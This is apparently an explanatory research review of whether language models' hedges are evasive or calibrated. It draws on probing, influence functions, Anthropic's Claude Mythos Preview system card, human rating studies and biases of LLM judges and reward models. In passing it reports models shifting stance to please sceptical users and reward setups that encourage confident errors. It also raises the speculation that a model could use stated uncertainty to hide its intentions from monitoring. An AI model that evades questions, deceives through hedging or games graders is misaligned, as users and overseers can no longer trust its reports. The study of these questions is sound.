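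On climate questions, strong scepticism from the user made Llama more assertive. Its rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185, while its hedging barely changed. The judge chose the reply to the sceptical user in 63.6% of pairs. Mistral's replies hardly changed. Cheon describes Qwen's behaviour as "surface hedging", meaning that its tone softened but its position stayed the same.

The evidence for that last description is thin. Cheon reports a moderate rise in consensus phrases for Qwen, not a rise in hedges, and the comparison of pairs covers only Llama. Qwen also didn't hold its position in longer conversations. Its assertiveness fell more than that of the other two models after five turns of growing scepticism. The method is still useful, because a hedge that leaves the position clear is much less likely to be evasive than one that removes it.

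Cheon then trained probes to tell whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked steady because it didn't clearly represent the user's scepticism. If so, two models could respond to a sceptical user in the same way for different reasons, and no behavioural test would reveal the difference.

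But the reported confidence intervals imply only about 50 examples per model, which is very few for probes that weigh thousands of activations. Mistral may represent the user's scepticism in a form that the probe missed. Its replies did become more assertive when the scepticism continued for several turns, so the scepticism had some effect on it. The probes also detected the user's doubt, not the model's. To test whether Llama's representation of scepticism affected its replies, Cheon replaced some of its activations with those from the neutral version of the question. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the items, but the result was statistically inconclusive.

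A reader of Hoffman's post on taboos proposed also looking at the model's attention patterns. Attention weights determine how much each fragment of text draws on earlier fragments. A model that avoids a sensitive conclusion might give little weight to the sentence that states it, even when the next question depends on that sentence.

The suggestion is untested, but researchers could try it on the paired arguments from the carry-forward test. They could compare the weight a model gives to "a longer time at 150°F makes chicken safe" with the weight it gives to the matching sentence about glue. A low weight would be weak evidence by itself, since the model may already have copied the information to a later part of the text. They would also need to delete the sentence's activations and check whether the answer changed. If this changed the answer about glue but not the one about chicken, the model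 would have used only the conclusion about glue.

### How influence functions trace a hedge to training data

Activations show what happens in a model just before it hedges, but not why training led it to hedge. *Influence functions* estimate how the probability of a particular output would change if one training document had been given slightly more weight. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for each document, which would take far too much compute.

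The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose an output, such as "I genuinely don't know what I am", and calculate its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model produces it.
2. Calculate how a small change in each of the model's parameters would raise or lower that log-probability.
3. For each document, calculate how training on it would push the parameters.
4. Multiply the two figures for each parameter and add up the results. A positive total means the document makes the output more likely.

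In an invented model with only two parameters, raising the first increases the log-probability of the hedge at a rate of 2, and raising the second increases it at a rate of 1.

| Training document | Push on first parameter | Push on second parameter | Effect on the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on whether an AI can know its own mind | +0.01 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Bread recipe | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Story about a robot that is sure it is conscious | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

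An effect of +0.02 makes the hedge about 2% more likely. The full method also corrects for curvature, or how strongly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place:

influence = (effect of parameters on output) × (inverse of curvature) × (push from document)

A real model has billions of parameters, so even this calculation needs approximations. The result applies to small changes around the finished model and can miss what happened earlier in training. If thousands of documents teach the same habit, removing any one of them might make almost no difference. A high score is therefore a good reason to suspect a group of documents, but training a smaller model without them is a stronger test.

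### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview often hedged when users asked about its experiences, with sentences like "I genuinely don't know what I am". In the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic used influence functions to trace instances of this hedging. It often traced them to character data, which it uses to shape Claude's personality, and specifically to data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious.

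Anthropic considers hedging appropriate here because the model probably can't observe its own internal states reliably. It also says the hedges are varied and come from varied data, including examples of models explaining their capabilities, so the model isn't just reciting a script. But it calls the model's attraction to the subject excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

The card reports that the tracing retrieved character data "at high rates", but gives no figures. It also doesn't report how often the same search retrieves character data for the model's confident statements about itself, so the result may partly reflect that the hedges and the documents are both about Claude. Anthropic calls its method "first-order", which probably means it leaves out the curvature correction, but it doesn't give the formula.

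The evidence against a memorised script is mixed. When Mythos Preview answered 450 questions about its circumstances, no five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of its responses, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had opened 54% of its responses with "This is a question I". However, an independent welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research found that Mythos Preview most often hedged with "something that functions like", followed by a feeling. A count of five-word sequences could miss this four-word phrase because the next word changes with the feeling. The model could have learned a flexible template instead of a fixed script.

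### Interviews, and conversations without a user

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 interview the model about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, with around 50 interviews on each. In every interview, the model said it was highly uncertain about its moral patienthood, or whether its interests matter for their own sake. In 83% of them, it expressed concern that training had made its reports about itself unreliable. Its final summaries were often very long, and most of their text was about its uncertain moral patienthood.

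Readers can't use a hedge that appears in 100% of interviews to identify the less reliable answers, just as they can't use Model A's constant "70%". Repeating the hedge is reasonable when the question is always whether the model is a moral patient, since the right degree of doubt may be the same each time. It becomes a problem when the interviewer asks about memory or abusive users and the same doubt takes up most of the answer.

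Some independent evidence justifies the model's warnings that its self-reports may be wrong. Eleos found that, among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. It tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks, but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic compared the emotions the model expressed with activations that represent emotion concepts and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.46. These results concern preferences and the representation of emotions, not consciousness.

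Mythos Preview also raised its uncertainty without being asked. Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each model it tested, in which two copies of the model talked for 30 turns after being told they could act freely. Uncertainty was the main topic in 50% of Mythos Preview's conversations, and consciousness in fewer than 5%. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the older Claude Sonnet 4's conversations.

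A trained attraction to the topic explains the hedging in these conversations better than evasion does, because there was no user to placate and no awkward question to avoid. That attraction could also lengthen the hedges in ordinary conversations. In one exchange, a copy of the model told the other that its calm acceptance of uncertainty might be genuine or might just be "the mature-sounding position". The remark describes the problem well, but it may have come from the same training.

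Eleos held 259 interviews with two earlier versions of the model. When asked whether they were conscious, both versions said they were uncertain, but they usually gave a qualified yes when pressed for a more definite answer. That yes could be a view the model had been holding back, an honest best guess, or compliance with the request to choose. The published summary doesn't cover what happened when interviewers pushed equally hard for a no.

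Anthropic tested a related question with interviewers who led the model towards either positive or negative feelings about its situation. The interviewers swayed the model somewhat, but it typically kept its main position and resisted those it found too biased. This makes pure compliance a less likely explanation for the qualified yes, although how the model feels about its situation is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

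Mythos Preview can also give a definite answer to some questions about itself while adding a caveat. Anthropic showed it Claude's constitution and asked 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Each time, it began by saying yes, then pointed out that training on the constitution might have produced the endorsement.

### Does it matter if training produced the doubt?

*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, begins by comparing how three companies' models answer when asked whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 says it honestly doesn't know, GPT-5.4 says it doesn't think so, and Gemini 3.1 Pro says it doesn't believe so. The post offers two explanations for Claude's answer. Anthropic may have rewarded expressions of uncertainty and penalised confident claims, or Claude may have considered the reasons for uncertainty, with no penalty for disagreeing,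 and accepted them.

Anthropic's statements partly support each. The constitution explains why Claude's moral status is uncertain and invites Claude to question this. But in a podcast interview that the post quotes, Anthropic's Kyle Fish says the company aims for Claude to respond with uncertainty that reflects Anthropic's own, and that training overwhelmingly shapes such answers. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it would like to avoid directly training the model to make assertions of this kind. The post takes this as a sign that Anthropic had done such training, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

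The post argues that it matters whether a model holds the doubt it expresses, even if the words are the same. It compares a model trained to express doubt it doesn't hold with Chinese models that deny facts they appear to know. If Claude's doubt were only a performance, it would also undermine Anthropic's aim of giving Claude values that are genuinely its own.

But reward can also produce informative doubt. Damani and colleagues, for example, used it to train a model to state its confidence accurately. Training presumably also shaped the denials from GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so their origin is no reason to prefer them to Claude's answer. The post's two explanations can also both be true, because a developer can train a model on good reasons and also reward the conclusion those reasons support.

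The origin does affect how much a user can learn from the answer. If Claude says it is uncertain because Anthropic is, the answer may be right, but it adds no independent evidence to what Anthropic has already said. The comparison with censored models holds only if Claude has a different view that it isn't expressing. The qualified yes in Eleos's interviews is a reason to investigate whether Claude has such a view, but it is too ambiguous to establish that it does.

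Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it was putting on an act, by breaking down its activations into recognisable features in answers where it discussed its circumstances. In one answer, features linked to acting and hypocrisy became active when the model described itself as "fully present". These features aren't clear evidence of an act, because the answer was about performing contentment and they may only have reflected that subject. A probe for evasive hedging would have the same problem when a model discusses evasion without being evasive.

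At the end of the post, Opus 4.6 suggests that a model might use uncertainty to hide its real intentions from monitoring. The post doesn't test this, and a model's speculation about a related model is weak evidence.

The hedging seems to have continued in later Claude models, though the evidence here comes from one commentator and doesn't measure how common it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he calls the next model's active uncertainty "the right attitude". His notes on the model after that, in *Claude Opus 5*, mention frequent hedging similar to that of other recent models. His complaint about Opus 4.7 and his praise for Opus 4.8 could both apply to the same model, since doubt that comes from training can still be justified.

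Researchers could separate two causes of hedging by training one copy of a model on the reasons for uncertainty and rewarding another only for expressing it. They would then give both copies new evidence about how such models work, some favouring consciousness and some counting against it. If a copy's doubt about whether it is conscious stayed the same whatever the evidence, that doubt would be a fixed response. Researchers could also ask each copy about things they can check, such as which of two tasks it will choose. If a copy hedged more on the predictions that turned out wrong, its doubt would be informative even if training had produced it.

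## Can human raters tell the two apart?

Finding out why a model hedged requires access to its activations or training data, but most judgements of hedging come from people who read and rate replies. Whether they can recognise evasion depends on what they are asked and what they can see.

### Three rating tasks

Suppose a rater reads the reply "It may be fine, but it depends on the person" to the painkiller question. A researcher could ask the rater for any of three judgements, each of which needs different evidence.

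| Task | Question | Evidence the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two replies is better? | Both replies, and a sense of what users want |
| Correctness | Is this reply true? | The facts about the two medicines |
| Warrant | Does the hedge fit the model's confidence? | The model's other answers, or another estimate of its confidence |

Only the last task concerns evasion, which raters can't establish from a single reply. A pharmacist might guess that a capable model can give the standard answer and is withholding it, but the same guess would be wrong about a weak model that can't.

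Results from one rating task don't carry over to another. In tests with a benchmark called EMBER, people who judged only correctness barely penalised hedges. Raters seem to penalise hedges at least slightly when they are asked to choose the better reply instead.

### What preference data reward

Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of replies, so that it predicts how much raters would like a reply. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. The finding about preferences comes from Zhou and colleagues, who counted markers of doubt and certainty in four public datasets used to train one open reward model.

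Weakeners such as "perhaps" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners such as "certainly" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In paired comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

These differences are small, and hedged replies may have lost for other reasons, such as being less informative. Also, one of the datasets is named "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so its pairs may not reflect human choices.

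The reward model's scores showed a much clearer pattern. Zhou and colleagues gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. The table compares its scores with the share of people who would rely on a reply with the same kind of opening.

| Opening | People who would rely on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 86% | 4.03 |
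| Strengthener ("I'm certain it's...") | 89% | 0.82 |
| Weakener ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | 10% | −1.86 |

The gap between plain openings and strengtheners is larger than the gap between strengtheners and weakeners, so training on these scores would favour bare assertion over any comment on confidence. Of the wrong answers Sadi and colleagues collected from recent models in 2026, only 2.1% were openly assertive, while 73.2% fell into the middle category, which includes plain statements. This fits the reward model's scores but doesn't show that raters caused the problem.

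Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models used more weakeners than strengtheners. Afterwards, they used more strengtheners. This is better evidence that preference training matters, but the models are from 2023 or earlier, and the Llama 2 comparison covers two stages of training at once.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested the effect of wording alone by placing an expression of uncertainty in front of otherwise unchanged answers. It reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. This result may not carry over to human raters, because reward models can exaggerate a mild human preference or pick up a bias of their own.

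### How people act on a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn from experience which hedges to trust. Three groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a game about obscure capital cities. In each round they chose whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Players got feedback after every round.

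In one group, the AI hedged only its wrong answers, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. In a second group, the AI gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% later, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then. In the last group, the AI hedged five right answers instead. Players averaged 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

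Misplaced confidence thus did more lasting damage than misplaced doubt. But the recovery doesn't show that players had learned to spot unwarranted hedges, because the AI had stopped producing them. The figures may also overstate how well ordinary users do, since the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that people working with an AI accept its statements less often when it hedges, whether or not the hedge is deserved. In one condition, the AI hedged on exactly the turns where it was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on the correct turns. In another condition, the AI hedged according to its own estimated uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. On the correct turns that it hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The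 differences in this second condition were not statistically significant overall, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

### Assertive wording hides mistakes

Wording also affects people who are specifically asked to look for errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some replies cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

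| Instruction to the model | Replies with an error, according to crowdworkers | Replies with an error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious replies than in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found the opposite. In authoritative replies, the crowdworkers reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of 48 to 59 replies per row, so 12.5% and 24.6% would be 6 and 14 replies. These counts are too small to show that cautious replies really contained fewer errors, but the crowdworkers' undercount of errors in authoritative replies is large.

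People also rated assertive replies as better, with assertiveness and overall quality correlating at 0.68. Tone can't explain all of that correlation, because the cautious instruction told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under that instruction.

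Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a reply written for a different request. Raters marked these replies as less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts independently of the request. In the warrant task, a rater who finds a hedge annoying could similarly mark it as unwarranted.

### One hedge, many readings

Readers disagree about what hedges mean. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled asking colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed that "probable" should mean 75%, give or take 12 points. Readings of "possible" varied even more widely in the studies that Ulmer and colleagues collected.

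Zhou and colleagues' reliance data show which phrases divide people most. Each figure comes from about 25 people.

| Opening words | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |

Nearly everyone would look up an answer that began "I'm not sure", but the group split about 16 to 9 on "I believe". These responses are decisions rather than probability estimates, so two people could read a phrase the same way and still act differently because one is more careful.

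*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* has the largest set of human ratings. Tao and colleagues gathered 50,000 scores from 0 to 100, five for each of 10,000 sentences written to convey one of five levels of confidence. Some workers carelessly gave 100 to outright refusals, which the instructions said to score as 0. The researchers therefore calculated the average and standard deviation at each level using only scores from workers who always scored refusals correctly. They then discarded every score, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the average for its level.

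After this, 12,762 scores remained, about a quarter of the total. If everyone's scores had followed the same bell curve as the careful workers' scores, about two thirds would have remained. Only 1,622 sentences still had the three scores needed for the final test set.

This screening removes honest disagreement along with careless scores. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They also trained a small program to turn hedges into numbers. Its typical error is about 7 points, measured against the average of the scores that passed screening, so an individual reader could differ from the program by much more.

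Averaging can also make a model look more faithful than it is to any real reader. Suppose half of all readers take "I believe" to mean 0.3 and half take it to mean 0.7, and the model's confidence is 0.5. The average reading is 0.5, so the faithfulness score is a perfect 1. Yet every reader is misled by 0.2, and the score calculated separately for each of them is 0.8. This follows from a general rule:

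|average reading − confidence| ≤ average of |reading − confidence|

A score built on the average reader can therefore overstate how well a hedge informs people, but it can never understate it.

### Do raters agree on what counts as evasive?

Studies measure agreement between raters with kappa or a similar statistic, alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Hedge words are hard to code consistently, and Sadi and colleagues initially reached a kappa of 0.50. Evasion is even harder to code, and the most detailed studies of it concern politicians and other public figures.

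*Did they answer?* (Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues, 2021) collected judgements of 1,000 replies by witnesses at US congressional hearings. Raters first classified whether the witness answered, shifted the question or signalled that they couldn't answer, and then judged whether the witness was sincere. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.65 for the form of the reply and only 0.38 for sincerity. In one case, two raters agreed that Mark Zuckerberg was signalling that he couldn't answer, but one thought he was honest and the other thought he was stalling.

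The raters' feelings about the witness explained only part of that disagreement, since grouping raters with similar feelings increased agreement only slightly. The disagreement closely resembles the problem with a chatbot's "I don't know". The researchers found that the same three items, "I", "not" and a question mark, were most strongly associated with both honest and dishonest versions of "can't answer".

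In *PolERo* (2026), Ștefan and Nisioi had three trained annotators sort replies by Romanian presidents into nine categories. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.68 overall but varied widely between categories.

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Claims not to know | 0.88 |
| Answers explicitly | 0.86 |
| Answers too generally | 0.46 |
| Deflects to another point | 0.36 |

In one deflection, a president was asked whether forests were a matter of national security and replied that they were a matter of "national spirit" and that he was confident things would improve. Chatbots also often evade questions by being vague or changing the subject, and these annotators agreed least on those forms of evasion. Their high agreement on claims of ignorance shows that they could recognise such a claim, but not that they could tell whether it was true.

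Annotators of US presidential interviews also disagree. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, had language models sort replies from these interviews into the same nine categories and found that some of the models' apparent errors reflected disagreement among the annotators. Ordinary raters might agree less than the Romanian annotators, who were women of similar age (22 to 24) with training in psychology, passed a screening quiz, and discussed difficult cases with an expert.

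A competition based on the US interviews handles disagreement by accepting any label that an annotator chose, as *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains. This avoids treating a single reading as the right one, but it makes the most disputed replies the easiest to guess correctly. With nine possible labels, a random guess succeeds a third of the time if three annotators all choose different labels, but only a ninth of the time if they agree.

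### How raters' tastes could train both faults

On factual questions, there is fairly good evidence that raters' preferences contribute to models' confident errors. People miss errors in assertive replies and rate those replies higher, reward models give hedged replies lower scores, and models hedge less after preference training. Grading that rewards guessing also encourages confident errors, so the evidence doesn't show how many of them are due to raters.

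On sensitive questions, raters could encourage vagueness even if most of them like a clear answer. Suppose raters are evenly divided on whether eating meat is wrong. Each compares a reply that takes a side with one that only lists the views. In this invented example, raters choose the verdict 70% of the time when they agree with it and 10% of the time when they don't. Either verdict then wins only 40% of its comparisons:

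(70% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 40%

The list wins 60% of the time against either verdict, so training would favour it. If all the raters agreed with a verdict, that verdict would win 70% of the time, and training would no longer favour the list.

This explanation is plausible, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues tested it. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other fault, which counts against the idea that raters generally like evasive answers. However, few of the requests in their study were sensitive, and an answer that lists several views is less obviously unhelpful than a refusal.

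Vagueness can also come from a developer's instructions. In the same study, Llama 2 answered the request for a sloe gin recipe by warning that making it might be illegal and that some recipes might be toxic. Human preferences had played a large part in its training, but its prompt also included an instruction to avoid harmful content, so either the training or the prompt could explain the warning.

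### Rating designs that would help

The most direct improvement is to show raters the model's repeated answers. Next to "It may be fine", they would see whether the model answered yes in 20 runs out of 20 or in 11 out of 20. To check that raters use this information, a researcher could swap the two counts and see whether the raters' judgements change. On contested questions, the model might give the same evasion in every ordinary run, in which case raters would need to see which answer it gave when pushed equally hard towards each side.

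Researchers can also test the raters, using pairs of replies that have the same wording but different known levels of confidence. The table shows invented results for two raters.

| | Calls unwarranted hedges evasive | Calls warranted hedges evasive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Rater 2 | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

Rater 1 catches more evasive hedges than Rater 2 but mostly objects to hedging of any kind, while Rater 2 can tell evasive hedging from calibrated uncertainty. The test should also include unhedged replies from models that are uncertain, so that a rater who never objects to confident wording doesn't pass as a good judge of faithfulness.

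Researchers should ask about commitment and quality separately. A rater could first state what the reply claims and how likely it makes the claim sound, and then judge whether it answers the question. Ferracane and colleagues' two-step questions also show where raters begin to disagree. A different rater should score quality, because Hosking and colleagues found that checking for particular errors first changed people's overall scores. Researchers should also keep each rater's reading of a hedge, not just the average.

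Recording the rater's own position on contested questions would also help. If raters prefer a list of views to a verdict mainly when they disagree with the verdict, that would be direct evidence that training on ratings from people who disagree with each other can make a model vague.

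## Can automated graders tell the two apart?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most studies of hedging use an LLM judge for at least part of the work. They use judges for four tasks: finding the hedges in a reply, deciding whether two answers contradict each other, scoring how decisive a claim sounds, and labeling whole replies as evasive. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

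Liu and Cohan, who studied what models mean by their hedge words, compared their judges with people on the first three jobs.

| Job | What the judge needs to see | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hedges | One sentence | Precision 0.97, recall 1.0 |
| Spotting contradictions | Two answers to the same question | 98% of labels |
| Scoring decisiveness | One claim or reply | Correlation of 0.68 |
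| Labelling evasion | The reply and evidence of the model's confidence | Not tested |

Evasion is the hardest thing to label because the grader usually has only the reply, and the same words can be honest from one model and evasive from another.

### Where judges are reliable

On 300 samples, the judge that detected hedges found all of them, and 97% of the hedges it reported were real. The samples were easy, though, because Liu and Cohan had prompted the models to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence.

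There is also good evidence that automated graders can detect contradictions, which researchers count to estimate a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan's judge matched the human labels on 98% of 300 examples. In the 2024 faithfulness study, Yona and colleagues calculated confidence scores for 100 examples using the judge's labels, then again using their own. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97.

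The correlation can be high even when a judge makes a consistent error. If a judge marked too many contradictions and so lowered every confidence score by 0.1, the correlation would stay at 0.97, but every unhedged answer would look more overconfident than it was. The 98% agreement on labels makes a large error of this kind unlikely for short factual answers. Contested questions are harder to judge because it can be unclear whether two statements, such as "Eating meat is usually wrong" and "Eating meat can be justified", contradict each other.

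### Good averages can hide bad scores

Liu and Cohan checked their judge's decisiveness scores in two ways, with very different results. First, the judge scored 1,760 sentences containing 16 common hedges, and its average for each hedge was close to people's readings. "Likely" got 0.71 from the judge and 0.70 from people. The largest gap was for "probably not", which got 0.33 from the judge and 0.25 from people.

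They then compared scores for 800 individual texts of various lengths. The best of eight judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a correlation of 0.68 with the average human rating, so its scores accounted for less than half of the variation in those ratings. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had lower correlations of 0.55 and 0.62.

Both results can be true because a judge's errors can cancel out in an average, as can differences in how readers interpret a hedge. Suppose a judge scores half the sentences containing "likely" at 0.9 and the other half at 0.5. Its average matches people's average of 0.7, but every score is off by 0.2, and these errors can distort a faithfulness score.

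Yona and colleagues also checked the decisiveness scores only as averages for each hedge. Tao and colleagues, who compared 80 models, tested their judge on 7,800 artificial sentences such as "Laura believes it is unlikely that their boss owns a blue car." The judge ranked the hedge words sensibly, but the replies it scored in the study contained explanations and sometimes ignored the required format.

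The judge tended to score such replies as doubtful, which gave small models a misleadingly high AUROC. The smallest Qwen3 model got only 25% of the questions right but reached 0.763, while a version with over 50 times as many parameters reached 0.705. Tao and colleagues also told the judge to give a confidence of 0 to any reply that "punts the question", so "I have no idea" and "I don't give opinions on this" would both count as complete doubt.

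### Hedges can change a verdict on the facts

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, the first systematic test of how hedges affect LLM judges. It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of replies to instructions. GPT-4o added common weakeners ("I'm not sure") or strengtheners ("very confidently") without changing the facts, and people checked the results. A judge of correctness should therefore give the same verdict with or without these phrases.

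For the factual questions, each judge saw a reference answer and had to mark the model's answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges agreed with the human verdict on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers: plain / hedged | Wrong answers: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 67.9% / 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 85.3% / 89.8% |
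| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 88.6% |

Llama 3 8B marked far more answers as incorrect when they were hedged, whether they were right or wrong, which is why it seems much better at catching hedged wrong answers. Larger models were usually steadier, but GPT-4o's accuracy on right answers fell 19 points when they were hedged, while the older GPT-4 Turbo's rose two. Strengtheners, which express certainty, had less effect, lowering accuracy on right answers by at most 4.9 points.

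Not every changed verdict was clearly a mistake. One hedged answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character. A strict judge could reasonably treat that as declining to answer.

For the instructions, the judge had to pick the correct reply from each pair. GPT-4o did so 93.3% of the time when both replies were plain, 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged, and 96.2% when only the wrong one was hedged. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the correct reply was hedged.

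Lee, Hwang and colleagues also gave 100 of the factual questions to nine people, with three people judging each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300. The sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious. The judges agreed with one another somewhat less about hedged answers (a kappa of 0.68) than about plain ones (0.79).

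Hedges can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies. When it had a reference answer, the same judge had lost just three points on hedged right answers, which suggests that a reference helps a judge ignore the wording. But the two models' replies may sometimes have been equally correct, and an unnecessary hedge is then a fair reason to prefer the other reply.

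### Do newer judges still penalise hedges?

Assertive wording still sways judges from 2025, although it sways the strongest much less than the weakest. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of replies that people had already ranked. A language model made the better reply less assertive and the worse one more assertive, and tried to preserve the content of both. The table shows the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

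| Judge | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.3% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus did worst even though its developers trained it specifically to judge. By the same measure, about 4% of GPT-4o's right verdicts in EMBER became wrong when the correct reply was hedged and the wrong one was made to sound more certain. The two tests use different replies, so this doesn't show that the bias has grown, but it doesn't suggest that the bias has disappeared either.

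The measure makes strong judges look more biased than they are, because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points over 4,504 pairs, so many of its changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. Prometheus changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, a net loss of 20 percentage points.

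Reward models show the bias too. *One Bias After Another*, which found the 22.6% average drop in accuracy on hedged correct answers, also compared wrong answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models scored the unhedged wrong answer higher, although the hedged one is less misleading. Two of them were Skywork models that had done well in the tests of assertive wording. The short answers may explain some of the difference, since a hedge makes up a larger share of a short answer. The 22.6% average also includes weaker models.

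The researchers reduced the bias by finding the direction p in a reward model's activations h that separates hedged answers from plain ones. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

corrected activations = h − (p · h)p

Afterwards, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. This is an improvement, but it ties the reward for hedging to the reward model's ability to identify the right answer rather than to the chatbot's confidence. A chatbot could still earn a higher reward for needlessly hedging on a question it could answer reliably if the reward model couldn't identify the right answer.

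A judge that checks individual claims can make the opposite mistake and reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, penalizes excess hedging so that the model can't gain reward by hedging systematically. The number of hedges allowed depends on the description's length, and each extra one multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. But the penalty counts hedges without checking whether they are warranted, so an honest description of a blurry photograph could lose as much reward as an evasive description of a clear one.

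### A judge can share the model's habits

If developers train a judge and a chatbot on similar data and to similar standards, the judge may grade the chatbot's evasions as balanced. Suppose a user asks which argument about eating meat is stronger, and the chatbot lists the arguments without comparing them. A judge trained to answer the same way might give the reply full marks. The judge's instructions can encourage this. For example, Anthropic's scale for acknowledging opposing views gives its highest score to replies so hedged that their position is hard to find.

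Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably improve verdicts, because the judges' errors were not independent. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority would be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but the paper's formula gives only 81.6% if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5.

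The same paper found that stronger judges were less biased, but it tested the effects of reply order and length, not hedging. Reversing the order of two replies changed 32% of a small Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

A bias that graders share can affect a test designed to find it. To test the effect of assertive wording, Zhou, Huang and colleagues started with 500 pairs of replies, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten versions, and kept the 351 pairs on which its judgment matched the original human preference. They dropped the rest because the rewriting might have changed the content. But if Gemini's judgment differed because the assertive wording swayed it, the filter removed the kind of case the test was meant to detect. The published rates may therefore be too low for biases that other judges share with Gemini.

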